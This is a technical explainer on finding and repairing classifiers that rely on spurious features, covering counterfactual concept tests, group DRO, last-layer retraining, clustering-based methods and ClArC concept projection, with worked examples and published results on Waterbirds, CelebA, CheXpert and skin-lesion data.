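*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations and concludes that some may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features. The two results can both be true, because a person looking at the explanations may miss a difference that a statistical measure detects. In practice, explanations are more useful for following up a suspicion than for ruling out flaws nobody has thought of.

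### Adding and removing the concept

A counterfactual test checks a suspected cause directly by adding or removing the concept and nothing else, as in the causal concept effect. Adebayo and colleagues used one to make sure that their flawed networks really were flawed. Their spurious score for feature c and class j is

SC = P( f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

where x + c is image x with the feature added. It is the share of images, among those that the network had not already assigned to class j, that move to class j when the feature appears. The team called a network flawed if the score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every feature and class.

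For an error slice, it helps to test the suspected concept in both directions. If the concept causes the errors, adding it to inputs the model gets right should produce errors, and removing it from inputs the model gets wrong should correct some of them. *TRUE* (2026) applies this test to a language model's reasoning. It adds a suspected source of failure to problems the model has solved and removes or simplifies it in problems the model has failed, recomputing the correct answer whenever the edit changes it. It then uses Shapley values to divide the effect among several suspected sources. The burger photographs would need a similar comparison, with only the fries removed, only the bread removed, and both removed.

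The size of the effect also matters. The detector of collapsed lungs caught 99% of cases with a drain and 85% of those without, a gap of 14 points. If erasing the drains from the first group's images lowered detection to 85%, reliance on drains could account for the whole gap. If detection fell only to 95%, drains would account for 4 points, and the other 10 would need another explanation, such as the smaller size of untreated collapses.

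A counterfactual test compares each input with an edited version of itself, so it needs fewer examples than a comparison of two separate groups. Suppose adding a fence to 100 photographs of dogs turns 12 correct predictions into errors and corrects 2 wrong ones. If the fence had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time.

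But the edit itself can affect the prediction. Painting over a drain may leave a smudge, and a pasted fence may have unnaturally sharp edges. A control edit of similar size that doesn't change the concept, such as painting over a patch of skin beside the drain, shows how much of the effect comes from the editing. A generative model can make smoother edits, but it may also change other concepts, as with the bicycles that came with cars.

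The test should also use inputs that share the slice's other concepts. The cat classifier in the earlier example did badly in dim light only outdoors, so darkening indoor photographs would probably make dim light look almost harmless.

### A short checklist

1. Write down the description before looking at new data, precisely enough for two people to sort the same images in the same way.
2. Collect new examples that match it, including those the model gets right, and count the errors.
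3. Correct for the number of subgroups on the shortlist, and treat a small sample that shows no gap as inconclusive.
4. Compare the subgroup with examples of the same class, or use measures that do not depend on the share of positive cases.
5. Add and remove the suspected concept in the same inputs, with a control edit, and check how much of the gap it explains.

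## Retraining with more weight or data for the failing subgroup

Once a team has confirmed that a model fails on a subgroup, the most direct repair is to retrain it, either with more examples of the subgroup or with more weight on the existing ones in the loss. The team doesn't have to locate the concept inside the model, because training adjusts the parameters. But someone usually has to label which examples belong to the subgroup, and the methods differ mainly in how many of these labels they need.

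### Collecting examples of the subgroup

Yu and colleagues tested whether knowing the error slice helps a team choose which images to collect. Their search had returned two slices for a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA: blond men, and women without blond hair in vintage-style pictures. They simulated data collection by adding validation images to the training set, either the blond men and the images from the second slice, or the same number of images chosen at random. They retrained the classifier three times for each version.

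They did the same for a classifier that labels patients in CheXpert X-rays as ill or healthy. The slices were frontal views of ill patients and left-side views of healthy ones.

| Training data | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CheXpert, average | CheXpert, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 95.3% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 40.3% |
| **With random images** | 95.3% | 42.4% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
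| **With guided images** | 95.4% | 59.8% | 88.7% | 70.1% |

On CelebA, guided collection raised worst-group accuracy by 22 points, while random collection raised it by less than 5. The standard deviations were 3 points or less, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. Average accuracy barely changed.

Guided collection needs no group labels on the existing training data, only a description that lets people recognise new examples. Real collection is harder than this simulation, in which the added images came from the same source as the rest and already had class labels. A hospital that needs more X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs might have to get them from another hospital, whose scanner could leave its own mark on the images, creating a new spurious feature.

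The repaired classifier also still got 40% of its worst group wrong, probably because blond men remained a small share of the training set.

### Group DRO

A team that cannot collect more examples can give the existing ones more weight, most simply by sampling every group equally often. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts about 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues found that this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA.

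Giving smaller groups more weight did not help on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never", which are common in the contradictions. Worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.8%. Weighting by size is based on the assumption that the rarest group needs the most help, and here it seems to have overemphasised that group at the expense of the others.

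Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) sets the weights by how badly the model is doing on each group. Its objective is

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and the sum runs over those examples. Group DRO therefore minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss.

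Training only on the current worst group would make the model lurch from one group to another. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternate between two updates:

1. Multiply each weight by exp(η L_g), where η is a step size, and divide all the weights by their new sum.
2. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

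Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights, η is 1 and the losses are as follows. (The losses are invented.)

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Landbird on land** | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.105 | 0.135 |
| **Waterbird on water** | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.221 | 0.150 |
| **Landbird on water** | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.350 | 0.165 |
| **Waterbird on land** | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4.482 | 0.549 |

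The exponentials add up to 8.158, and 4.482 / 8.158 is 0.549. Waterbirds on land now account for 55% of the weight, compared with about 1.2% in ordinary training. If the losses stayed the same for another round, their share would rise to 82%, so a step size of 1 is very large. With a step size of 0.01, their share would rise only from 25% to 25.2% in the first round, which gives the model time to improve on the group before its weight grows much more.

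Fixed weights cannot always replace Group DRO. Some set of fixed weights leads to the same solution if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), but this is not guaranteed for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues construct a small non-convex example in which Group DRO reaches a worst-group loss of 0.6, while any fixed weighting leaves it at 1.0.

#### Why it needs strong regularisation

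A large network can fit even the exceptions in its training data, as happened on Waterbirds. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups barely changes it. With the usual settings on CelebA, Group DRO reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group, the same as ordinary training.

Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, restores the difference between group DRO and ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues used a penalty on large weights, 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Under this penalty, ordinary training kept its average loss low by fitting the rare group poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.3%. Group DRO cannot lower its loss that way, and its worst-group accuracy was 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

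Stopping training early worked about as well, with 86.0% and 88.3%. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help the language model, but early stopping did. Group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training stopped at the same point.

Accuracy on small groups can still be lower for new images than for training images. For the heavily penalised Waterbirds model, it dropped by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. The team therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C at 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training focuses on the smaller group for longer. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

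Group DRO needs group labels for every training example and for the validation set, because worst-group validation accuracy determines the penalty, the stopping point and C.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting needs far fewer group labels. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) take a network trained in the ordinary way and freeze everything except the last layer, which computes the class scores W a(x) + b from the final activations a(x). They then refit W and b on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. This is logistic regression, so it takes minutes.

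The method works only if the activations already contain the relevant features. The researchers found that on Waterbirds, each class score is roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. Suppose a waterbird's shape adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a land background subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". If the new last layer cuts the background's effect to a third, the total becomes +1 and the prediction is correct, even though the network's representation of the bird has not changed.

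#### What ordinary training learns

The method's success suggested that a network can have the features it needs for a group and still fail on it. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds had a matching background. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Birds with matching background in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
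|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| **95%** | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| **100%** | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions could recognise the birds once the background was removed. However, all three networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so much of this ability may have come from pretraining.

A second experiment used no pretrained weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and, in the bottom half, a harder object that determined the class: another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit matched the class in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. A logistic regression on their activations could still identify the bottom digits and the clothing well, but not the cars and trucks. When the top digit didn't match the class in 1% of the training images, the regression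 succeeded on all three.

Ordinary training can therefore miss the relevant feature if it is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the training data contain no examples where the shortcut fails. Earlier work with other synthetic datasets also found networks that failed to represent some predictive features, and Kirichenko and colleagues accept that result.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) are less optimistic about ordinary training. In *Out of Spuriousity*, they argue that networks under-learn the relevant features when a shortcut is available. They illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points. An ordinary network separated the crescents almost entirely by the horizontal coordinate. When the researchers randomly switched off half of its weights during training and testing, the boundary curved and depended less on that coordinate.

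However, their own repair keeps the trained weights and learns which ones to switch off, so it also depends on the network already containing the relevant features. The disagreement is mostly about whether changing the last layer is enough to recover them.

Delzer and Bender object that the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set used in Deep Feature Reweighting. If that group has 8 examples, a balanced set of four groups has only 32 images, which may not represent the groups well. The images should preferably be ones the network did not train on, because reusing training images reduces the benefit. The method needs group labels only on a small held-out set, but that set must contain enough examples of the rare group.

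### Guessing the groups from mistakes

Just Train Twice removes the need for group labels on the training set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, rely on the fact that a network in the early part of training, or with strong regularisation, tends to fit the common pattern and get the exceptions wrong. The method has two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps, and put the training examples it misclassifies into an error set E.
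2. Train a new network on all the examples, counting those in E λ times:

minimise λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

If the first network misclassifies 200 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, including 40 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and λ is 50, the second network trains on the equivalent of 14,595 images. Waterbirds on land make up 2,016 of these, or 14%, up from 1.2% in the original training set.

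Liu and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with toxicity. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO.

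The method still needs group labels on a validation set, to choose λ and the length of the first stage. That length matters a lot because, as Le and colleagues point out, a network that fits nearly all its training data leaves too few mistakes to upweight. The method therefore cannot start from a finished model unless someone kept an earlier version.

Wrong labels are another risk, since an early network will often "misclassify" an image that an annotator labelled incorrectly. For example, the error set for the bone X-rays could include many degenerative joints labelled as normal, and giving those more weight would probably make the detector worse.

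### Guessing the groups by clustering

GEORGE uses clusters of activations in place of group labels. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) developed it to address hidden stratification. They reason that if two subclasses of a class had the same activations, the network would have to make the same predictions for both and would be equally accurate on them. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the activations separate the subclasses to some degree.

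GEORGE trains an ordinary network, takes the activations just before the output, reduces their dimensionality and clusters each class separately. Standard clustering tended to miss small groups, so the method first looks for more clusters than the researchers expect to need, then automatically discards the spurious ones. It then trains a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups. GEORGE needs only class labels, even for tuning, because it selects the version of the network with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster.

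In the table, precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to the failing subclass, and recall is the share of that subclass that falls in the cluster. The last two columns show accuracy on the worst subclass. The digit task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 after the team had removed 95% of the 8s.

| Data | Failing subclass | Precision | Recall | Ordinary training | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
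| **Digits** | The digit 8 | 54% | 74% | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| **Waterbirds** | Waterbirds on land | 19% | 91% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| **CelebA** | Blond men | 14% | 88% | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| **CelebA, pretrained embeddings** | Blond men | 93% | 68% | 40.3% | 87.3% |

Inaccurate clusters can still be useful. Only about one in five images in the Waterbirds cluster showed a waterbird on land, but that is nearly four times their share of the whole class. Better clusters help a lot, though. On CelebA, replacing the network's own activations with embeddings from a large pretrained model brought GEORGE close to the 89.3% that Group DRO reached with the true labels. On the other datasets the pretrained embeddings did worse, and it is hard to see how a team without any group labels would know which to use.

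Accuracy on the worst cluster can also overstate accuracy on the true worst group. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, worst-cluster accuracy was 76.8%, while true worst-group accuracy was 63.3%.

#### A failure that reweighting did not fix

The fourth dataset was ISIC, a public collection of skin lesion images to be classified as malignant or benign. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 excluding images with patches, and 0.875 when the only benign images were of lesions that had needed a biopsy.

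GEORGE found this last subclass in 70% of runs, although the clustering did not use its existing labels. In those runs, biopsied lesions made up at least 77% of one cluster and less than 7% of each of the others. But retraining barely improved performance, with AUCs of 0.912 and 0.876 on the two harder comparisons. Group DRO with the true subclass labels did no better, at 0.923 and 0.875.

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subclasses that a model neglects because they are rare from those that are inherently hard to tell from another class. Reweighting can help with the neglected subclasses. The biopsied lesions are probably the hard kind, since clinicians had also found them difficult and they were not especially rare, at 23% of the benign images. Knowing about them is still useful, because a hospital could set a different decision threshold for them.

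### Newer methods without group labels

#### ShortcutProbe

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for the shortcut in the activations, without naming it. If a network labels both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", the two images may share a feature that the network wrongly associates with that class, such as water. The method takes a trained network and a set of held-out images with class labels, and proceeds as follows:

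1. For each class, collect images that the network assigns to it correctly and images that it assigns to it wrongly. Prefer images on which the network is confident.
2. Learn a small set of directions, such that the part of the activations lying along them is enough to make the last layer repeat its prediction for both kinds of image. This part is the suspected shortcut.
3. Retrain the last layer to minimise λ L_all / L_shortcut, where L_all is the loss when the layer receives the full activations and L_shortcut is the loss when it receives only the suspected shortcut.

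Dividing by L_shortcut rewards the last layer for doing badly when it has nothing but the shortcut to go on. Zheng and colleagues compared the method with others when no group labels were available for training or tuning. Deep Feature Reweighting had to use a set balanced by class instead of by group. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
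| **Ordinary training** | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| **Just Train Twice** | 86.7% | 40.6% | 60.4% |
| **Deep Feature Reweighting** | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| **ShortcutProbe** | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

When Zheng and colleagues tested Just Train Twice on CelebA, it did worse than ordinary training. Liu and colleagues had published a score about twice as high, 81.1%, but they had group labels for tuning and Zheng and colleagues did not. The missing labels may not explain the whole difference, because Zheng and colleagues also gave every repair method only half of the validation set to train on.

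The Waterbirds column is weak evidence of how well the method works without group labels. The standard validation set contains a much larger share of mismatched birds than the training set, so retraining on it weakens the correlation even if nobody knows which birds are mismatched. A hospital's held-out X-rays would normally have the same proportion of drains as its training data. The method gained very little on Waterbirds when the images for retraining came from the training set.

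It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from finding the right directions. On CheXpert, retraining with random directions in step 3 still did better than leaving the shortcut term out. Two classes can also share features for good reasons. If a network confuses a landbird with a waterbird because both have long legs, the method may teach it to ignore legs.

#### Distance from the class centre

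*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal. An example with an unusual background may lie closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of its own. Suppose the activations have one coordinate for the background (2 for water, −2 for land) and another for the bird (1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds), and 95% of the backgrounds match the bird.

The average waterbird is then at (1.8, 1) and the average landbird at (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land, at (−2, 1), has a squared distance of 14.4 from the waterbird centre and 4.0 from the landbird centre, so the method puts it in a separate group. Averaging the centres of the two waterbird groups, (2, 1) and (−2, 1), gives (0, 1), which cancels out the background. The method learns to rescale each activation so that examples move towards these corrected centres, and retrains the last layer on equal samples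 from both groups.

Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 70.2% on CheXpert, and the repair took seconds once the ordinary network was ready. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.7%. The method needs only class labels, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss weaker shortcuts. If the background coordinate in the example were 1 or −1, the waterbird on land would be closer to its own centre (3.6 against 4.0), so the method would not detect it.

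### Adding edited images

All the reweighting methods need at least a few training examples that break the pattern, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation creates such examples. Delzer and Bender (Bender helped develop the method) describe it as an exchange between a biased student model and a teacher who judges its mistakes. The teacher is normally a person who knows the task.

One of their datasets consists of CelebA faces, and the task is to recognise smiles. Each picture has a watermark, which is usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. The method works in rounds:

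1. For each training image, a generative model makes a small, realistic edit that changes the student's answer, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling".
2. The teacher looks at the edited image. If the mouth now smiles, the student was right to change its answer, and the method discards the image.
3. If only the watermark has become bolder, the student relied on the wrong feature. The method adds the image to the training set with its original label, "not smiling".
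4. The student trains on the enlarged set, and the process starts again if necessary.

Each added image comes from the rare group, here unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, so the watermark becomes a worse predictor of the label.

The edits have to be realistic, because tiny changes that look like noise can also flip a network's answer without revealing what it relies on. The version that Delzer and Bender used guides a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with a smoothed copy of the student. It is designed to change one feature at a time, and it avoids repeating earlier edits of the same image, so one image can reveal several shortcuts.

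The method needs no group labels, but the teacher must judge every edited image. The share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class also measures progress, which is useful when worst-group accuracy can't be computed. In large experiments, an unbiased model can replace the human teacher, but a team that had such a model would have little reason to repair the student. Tasks with many classes require more edits and judgments, since each edit tests a change from one class to one other.

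In Delzer and Bender's comparison, which also covered concept removal, this was the most consistently effective method. It can work even when the training data contain no exceptions, whereas Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting can't be used without them. But the generator then has to produce a combination that may be missing from its own training data, such as an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. A watermark is easy to change separately, but removing a chest drain without altering the lung around it is likely to be much harder.

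## Removing a concept's direction from the activations

Given a vector v for a concept, such as the chest drain, a team can make a trained network insensitive to changes in its activations along v instead of adding or reweighting training examples. This requires some examples with and without the concept, but not a group label for every training image. The simplest version doesn't require retraining.

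*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known family of these repairs, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). In ClArC, an artifact is a spurious feature, such as a watermark on a photograph or a band-aid next to a skin lesion.

### Projecting the concept out

Projective ClArC adds one step to the network, between a chosen layer and the next one. It takes the layer's activations a and passes on

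h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where v has length 1, z is the mean activation of clean examples (those without the artifact) and I is the identity matrix. The product vᵀa measures how far the activations lie along v. The formula removes this amount and substitutes the amount for the average clean example. Every input then has the same position along v, so the later layers can't use it to tell inputs apart. The formula leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

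If the next layer computes a weighted sum wᵀa + b, the team can build the correction into its weights instead of adding a step:

w′ = w − (wᵀv)v, b′ = b + (wᵀv)(vᵀz)

Anders and colleagues state two assumptions behind the repair. All other concepts must lie at right angles to v, and clean examples must all have about the same position along v. If both hold, the repair barely changes clean examples.

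One of their tests used the ISIC 2019 images of skin lesions, in which colourful band-aids appear only next to harmless moles. When the researchers added the band-aid vector v to the activations at a middle layer, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.30. With the projection also applied, it was 0.96. This test is partly circular, because the projection cancels any added multiple of v, whether or not v represents band-aids. The researchers therefore also checked heatmaps, which showed that at a later layer v responded mainly to the band-aids, and that the projection made the network rely less on them and more on the lesion.

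The best layer for the projection depends on the artifact. On ImageNet, it worked better at an earlier layer for a laptop lid that looked nearly the same in every picture, and at a later layer for mannequin heads, which often appear in pictures of stoles and vary in position and pose.

The result also depends on the examples used to find v. Some pictures of stoles had rounded corners, and all of those showed the same person in the same blue stole. At the later layer, the projection mostly reduced the influence of the blue stole, which the network was supposed to recognise.

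A similar problem appeared in a network that classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as evidence for "male". Few women in the data wore collars, so the researchers computed v from pictures of men only. At a late layer, the projection corrected 8.4% of the men the network had misclassified and caused errors on 0.4% of those it had classified correctly. For women, it corrected 3.1% of the misclassified and caused errors on 0.9% of the correctly classified. If the network's accuracy for women matched its overall accuracy of 94%, the projection would correct about 2 errors per 1,000 women and introduce about 8.

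### The geometry of collateral damage

A projection can damage features other than the one it is meant to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer of a collapsed-lung detector has two activations. The first measures the visible edge of the collapsed lung, which is relevant to the task, and the second measures the drain. The drain's true direction is (0, 1), but the team estimates it as v = (0.6, 0.8), which is about 37 degrees off.

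An X-ray of a treated collapsed lung has activations a = (2, 1). With z = 0 for simplicity, the projection works as follows:

1. The position along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
2. The part to remove is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
3. The result is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

The task-relevant first coordinate falls from 2 to 0.8, and the second becomes −0.6. Removing the correct direction would have given (2, 0).

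The first coordinate falls by 1.2 for two reasons. The lung edge lies partly along v, and removing that part subtracts 0.72. Cancelling the drain subtracts the other 0.48, because the vector removed is tilted and lies partly along the first coordinate. In general, if a useful feature's direction has cosine c with v, the projection removes a share c² of the feature along its own direction. That share is 9% for a cosine of 0.3, 36% for 0.6 and 81% for 0.9.

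The effect on predictions can be even larger. Suppose the detector adds the two activations and predicts a collapsed lung if the sum is above 1.

| X-ray | Activations | Original score | Score with the correct direction removed | Score with v removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collapsed lung with drain** | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| **Collapsed lung without drain** | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.32 |
| **Healthy lung** | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

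After the projection, the detector misses both collapsed lungs, including the untreated one, which had no drain. Using the mean of the clean examples for z helps a little. If half of them are untreated collapsed lungs and half are healthy, z is (1, 0), and every score in the last column rises by 0.84, which puts all three X-rays on the correct side of the threshold. But the gap between the untreated collapse and the healthy lung is still only 0.32, down from 2 before the repair, so small differences between patients could cause errors.

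This kind of overlap can be large in real networks. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) trained networks on computer-generated birds of ten classes and added ten kinds of background object to pictures of one class only. In one network, the vector for one of these objects had a cosine of 0.90 with the average direction of a class the object had never appeared with. Projecting out all ten vectors reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 86.6% to 10.7%, about the same as guessing.

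In a network trained on skin lesions, clean images with pale skin or white patches lay far along the vector for light reflections. White patches may be relevant to the diagnosis, so removing that direction could discard useful evidence.

### Letting the later layers adapt

The projection leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so its weights are still suited to the old activations. Two other versions of ClArC train the later layers to stop using the artifact.

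Both require freezing every layer up to the one where the team computed v. If those layers changed, the network could start representing the drain along a different direction, and v would no longer describe it. Training the network to ignore v might even encourage this change, because the network could then keep using the shortcut.

#### Adding the artifact to every class

Augmentative ClArC adds the artifact to the activations instead of removing it. Anders and colleagues use the same formula, but z is the mean activation of examples with the artifact. During further training, the method applies this change to a random share of the examples from all classes. The later layers then receive activations that indicate a band-aid for cancers as well as harmless moles, so band-aids no longer help to predict the class.

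The researchers tested the idea on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the images of one digit. The original networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary test images, but the accuracy of some fell to about 10% when every test image had that colour. After further training with coloured images of all the digits, accuracy was close to 99% on both ordinary and coloured test images. This test avoids the circularity of adding v to the activations because the colour was added to the images themselves.

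When the researchers pasted artifacts into ImageNet training images, the method clearly helped with the cutting pattern in pictures of jigsaw puzzles. It made little difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, but that watermark had barely affected the network even before the method was applied.

#### Penalising sensitivity

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, train the later layers with a direct penalty on their sensitivity to the artifact. If g is the function that these layers compute from the activations, the total loss is

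L = L_label + λ (∇g(a(x)) · v)²

The dot product is the sensitivity that TCAV measures. Squaring it penalises changes in either direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the collapsed-lung example, the detector's weights are (1, 1), so its sensitivity along v is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and the penalty is 1.96λ. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by changing the weights to (1, −0.75). The scores are then 1.25 for the treated collapse, 2 for the untreated one, and 0 for the healthy lung, so all three predictions are correct. The projection failed on the same X-rays because it could not restore the weight on the lung edge.

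Because v is tilted, however, the drain now counts against a collapsed lung, with a weight of −0.75, when it should have no effect. A penalty of zero shows only that the network's output doesn't depend on v, and the output can still depend on whether there is a drain.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the three versions on four datasets. They brightened some hand X-rays used to estimate age, hid a nearly invisible pattern in some images of skin lesions, and added timestamps to ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish. The fourth dataset, CelebA, already contained an artifact, since people with collars in its photographs are less likely to have blond hair. The table gives the accuracy of one network, VGG-16, on clean images and then on images with the artifact.

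| Repair | Hand X-rays | Skin lesions | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.2% / 34.9% | 68.7% / 43.5% | 93.7% / 82.8% |
| **Projective** | 78.9% / 77.4% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 56.6% / 60.8% |
| **Augmentative** | 77.8% / 69.0% | 75.2% / 49.5% | 67.7% / 60.9% | 93.0% / 90.4% |
| **Gradient penalty** | 78.8% / 77.7% | 74.3% / 57.0% | 68.5% / 62.6% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

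The projection needs no training, and it did about as well as the gradient penalty on the hand X-rays and ImageNet. On CelebA, it lowered accuracy on clean images by 37 points. It did even worse with another network, EfficientNet-B0, whose accuracy on clean images of skin lesions fell from 84.2% to 19.7%. Testing a projection on one dataset therefore doesn't show that it is safe on another.

Across three networks and four datasets, the gradient penalty always gave the highest or joint-highest accuracy on images with the artifact. Accuracy on clean images sometimes fell, by up to 5.5 points. These results come from the method's developers, who chose λ on validation data. Setting λ too high reduced accuracy on all images.

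The penalty lengthened VGG-16's training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for an older method that penalises the influence of marked pixels. The older method also helped little with artifacts that cover the whole image, such as brightness, because the marked area then includes all the information needed for classification.

### Correcting only when a condition holds

The untreated collapse in the example had no drain, so there was no reason to change its activations. Bareeva and colleagues propose a reactive version of ClArC that applies the projection only to inputs that meet a condition. The network first processes the input normally and checks the condition. If the condition holds, it repeats the later layers with corrected activations.

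They tested applying the correction only when the network predicts a class associated with the artifact, only when a linear classifier detects the artifact in the activations, and only when both conditions hold. They also suggest applying it only when an explanation method finds that the artifact influenced the prediction, or when an expert asks for it.

If several artifacts are present, the method removes them together. With their vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the corrected activations are

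a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

where z is now the mean over examples that have none of these artifacts. The middle term prevents the formula from removing the same part twice when two vectors overlap.

Bareeva and colleagues tested the method on images of skin lesions with three artifacts: band-aids, skin markers and light reflections. They measured accuracy on clean images and on a second set in which they added a reflection to every image. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images first, then the accuracy on images with added reflections.

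| Correction | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| **Every image** | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
| **If the class matches** | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| **If the artifact is detected** | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| **If both hold** | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

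For ResNet-18, correcting every image lowered accuracy on clean images by 22 points, while the reactive versions lowered it by 0.3 points or less. Their benefit on images with reflections is less consistent. With VGG-16, correcting every image raised accuracy on these images from 20.1% to 56.8%, but correcting only those with a detected artifact raised it to 27.6%. Bareeva and colleagues note that the conditions can be wrong, so the network may get no correction when it needs one. The detector was 93% accurate on held-out images, so it may have had trouble recognising the added reflections in particular.

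Correcting images only when the network predicts a particular class can also fail to protect clean images. In another test, the researchers taught a network to predict the second of two bird classes whenever a green box appeared. The vector for the box overlapped with the features of that class. Correcting every image reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. So did correcting only the images predicted as the second class, because the projection damaged the birds of that class. Correcting only when the box was detected kept accuracy at 97.6%.

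The reactive method limits how many inputs the projection damages, but not how much it damages each one. Better conditions for applying the projection therefore can't help if it fails on the inputs it was meant for. In the collapsed-lung example, the reactive method would leave the untreated patient's score at 2, but the treated patient's score would still fall to 0.2. Similarly, in the green-box test, the original VGG-16 correctly classified 27% of the pictures with the box, and the projection reduced this to zero.

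### Borrowing the concept from another model

A biased network may be a poor source for the direction v. If every red digit in the training data is a zero, the network can fit the data without representing "red" and "zero" separately. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) therefore takes the concept from a second network, the teacher, which was trained on a much larger and more varied collection of images.

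The method fine-tunes the biased network, or student, in four steps:

1. Run 50 to 150 images with and without the concept through both networks. For colour, these can be plain patches of colour and random shapes.
2. Train a small network to translate the teacher's activations into the student's.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the translated activations and use its normal as v.
4. Train the student on its usual task with an added concept loss.

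The concept loss is the absolute cosine of the angle between a gradient and v:

L_concept = |cos(∇L_p(a(x)), v)|, where L_p = (1/K) Σₖ ‖a(x) − Pₖ‖²

The points P₁ to P_K are the centres of K clusters of activations from the example's class, so L_p measures how far the example lies from what is typical of its class. The method can compute this loss at an inner layer, without using the rest of the network. Minimising 1 − L_concept instead of L_concept would make the student more sensitive to the concept.

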